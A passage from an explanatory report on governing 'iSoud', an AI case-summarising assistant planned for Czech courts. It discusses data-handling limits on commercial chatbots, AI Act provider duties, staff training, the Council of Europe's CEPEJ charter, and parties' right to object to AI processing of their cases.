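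Staff could ask for permission to use other tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, but only with public information. This would be a serious obstacle for iSoud if its model came from one of those companies. The lender's claim isn't public, even if a label replaces her name. iSoud would need a separate approval, or a model running in an environment the ministry accepts for non-public files.

Copilot could be classified as high-risk even though Microsoft sells it as a general assistant. Under the AI Act, anyone who changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. If the ministry recommended Copilot for drafting the reasons for decisions, the ministry could become the provider of a high-risk system, even though it didn't write the software.

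Liga lidských práv's *Opožděná digitalizace a její dopad na přístup ke spravedlnosti* (2025) is the Czech version of the League of Human Rights report that found no common method for using AI in the courts. It warns that without comprehensive training, staff will use the tools only selectively or without the necessary safeguards. By September 2025, staff had seminars, an online course on Copilot, a guide to writing prompts and ten rules for using AI safely. But a judge also needs to know whether to put a family file into Copilot, how to check a summary against the filings, and whether to keep the draft. A common method for iSoud should cover such questions before the assistant launches.

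The ministry's strategy for digital justice also requires it to state whether new information systems fit its overall design, according to Liga lidských práv. That would be a natural time to ask for iSoud's test results. A new cybersecurity law requires incident reporting and provides for checks on suppliers, which could matter if a foreign company supplies the model.

The ministry can decide which software may process court files, but it can't tell judges how to rule. The Vrchní soud v Praze (2026) said in its reply about AI-generated evidence that nobody prescribes which literature or rulings judges must draw on in that area. By the same logic, Policy 25 could require a judge to use iSoud securely, but not to follow its arguments.

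### Guidance from the Council of Europe

The Council of Europe's guidance isn't binding, but parts of it are more specific about judges than the AI Act is. In 2018 its commission CEPEJ adopted an ethical charter on AI in the courts with five principles: fundamental rights, non-discrimination, quality and security, transparency, and user control. Under user control, judges should be able to go back at any time to the decisions and data behind a result. For iSoud, this would mean linking every sentence of the summary to the page it came from, a feature Brejlová doesn't mention.

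Reiling, a former Dutch judge, also wants the judiciary to control the design and development of its AI and to make sure it works correctly. In one of her discussion exercises, which closely resembles the Czech situation, a justice ministry that runs the courts' IT decides that Copilot would save judges time by summarising case files, and adds it to their systems. She asks lawyers what else has to happen for this to work properly. If the ministry takes over iSoud, judges should at least help choose the model and be shown the test results.

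The charter also goes further than the AI Act on the parties' rights. It says courts should clearly inform people of any AI processing of their case before or during the proceedings, and people should be able to object so that a court hears them directly. The High Court could reply that a judge hears every case in which iSoud is used, so there is nothing to object to. It could still let the borrower ask the judge to work without iSoud. If parties did that in a tenth of cases, the courts would save about a tenth less time than they hope.
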